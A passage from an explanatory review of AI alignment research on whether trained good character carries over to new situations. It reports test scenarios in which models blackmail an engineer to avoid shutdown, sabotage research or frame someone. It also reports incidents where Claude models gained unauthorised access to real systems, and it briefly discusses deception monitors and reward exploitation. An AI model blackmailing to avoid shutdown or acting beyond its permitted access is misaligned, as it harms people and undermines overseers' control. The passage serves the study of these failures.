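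Choosing the monitor's test examples at random would hide these weaknesses, much as randomly chosen test data inflated language models' brain scores. A fairer test would use whole kinds of task left out of the monitor's training, preferably including some in which the model deceives in a way not found in the training examples.

### Does trained character carry over?

Developers also train models to behave well, but the training cannot cover every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what makes such training carry over to new situations. Their main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it acts on its own and can reach its goal by doing harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured the amount of text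 in tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads.

| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
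| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses what to do. These examples resemble the tests much less than the other examples do, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near copies. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on near copies had not improved results on assessments of other situations.

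This looks like evidence against direct fit, under which the most similar examples should help most. But the advice differed in quality as well as subject. Claude had rewritten each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this last rewrite, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no further training. The explanations in the answers therefore seem to matter a great deal, and the experiment does not separate their effect from the effect of the unfamiliar setting.

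Other training texts were even less like the tests. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training by trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on patterns of AI behaviour it learned from its original training text, including science fiction, and that the new documents change those patterns.

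Some of their results suggest that the character applies only partly. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. If good behaviour depended on a single disposition that the model always used, changing the name should make little difference.

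Nobody looked inside the models in these experiments for the variable that had changed, so the results could reflect either one general disposition or many local ones that happen to cover the tests. The tests were less informative for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its developers had trained it on dilemmas much like the ones tested. Its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods.

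Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that even the broader methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Cybersecurity tests in 2026 provided real cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a faulty set-up left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, but Anthropic still attributed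 the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier reports, so these failures may reflect weaknesses that training never removed as much as good character that failed to carry over.
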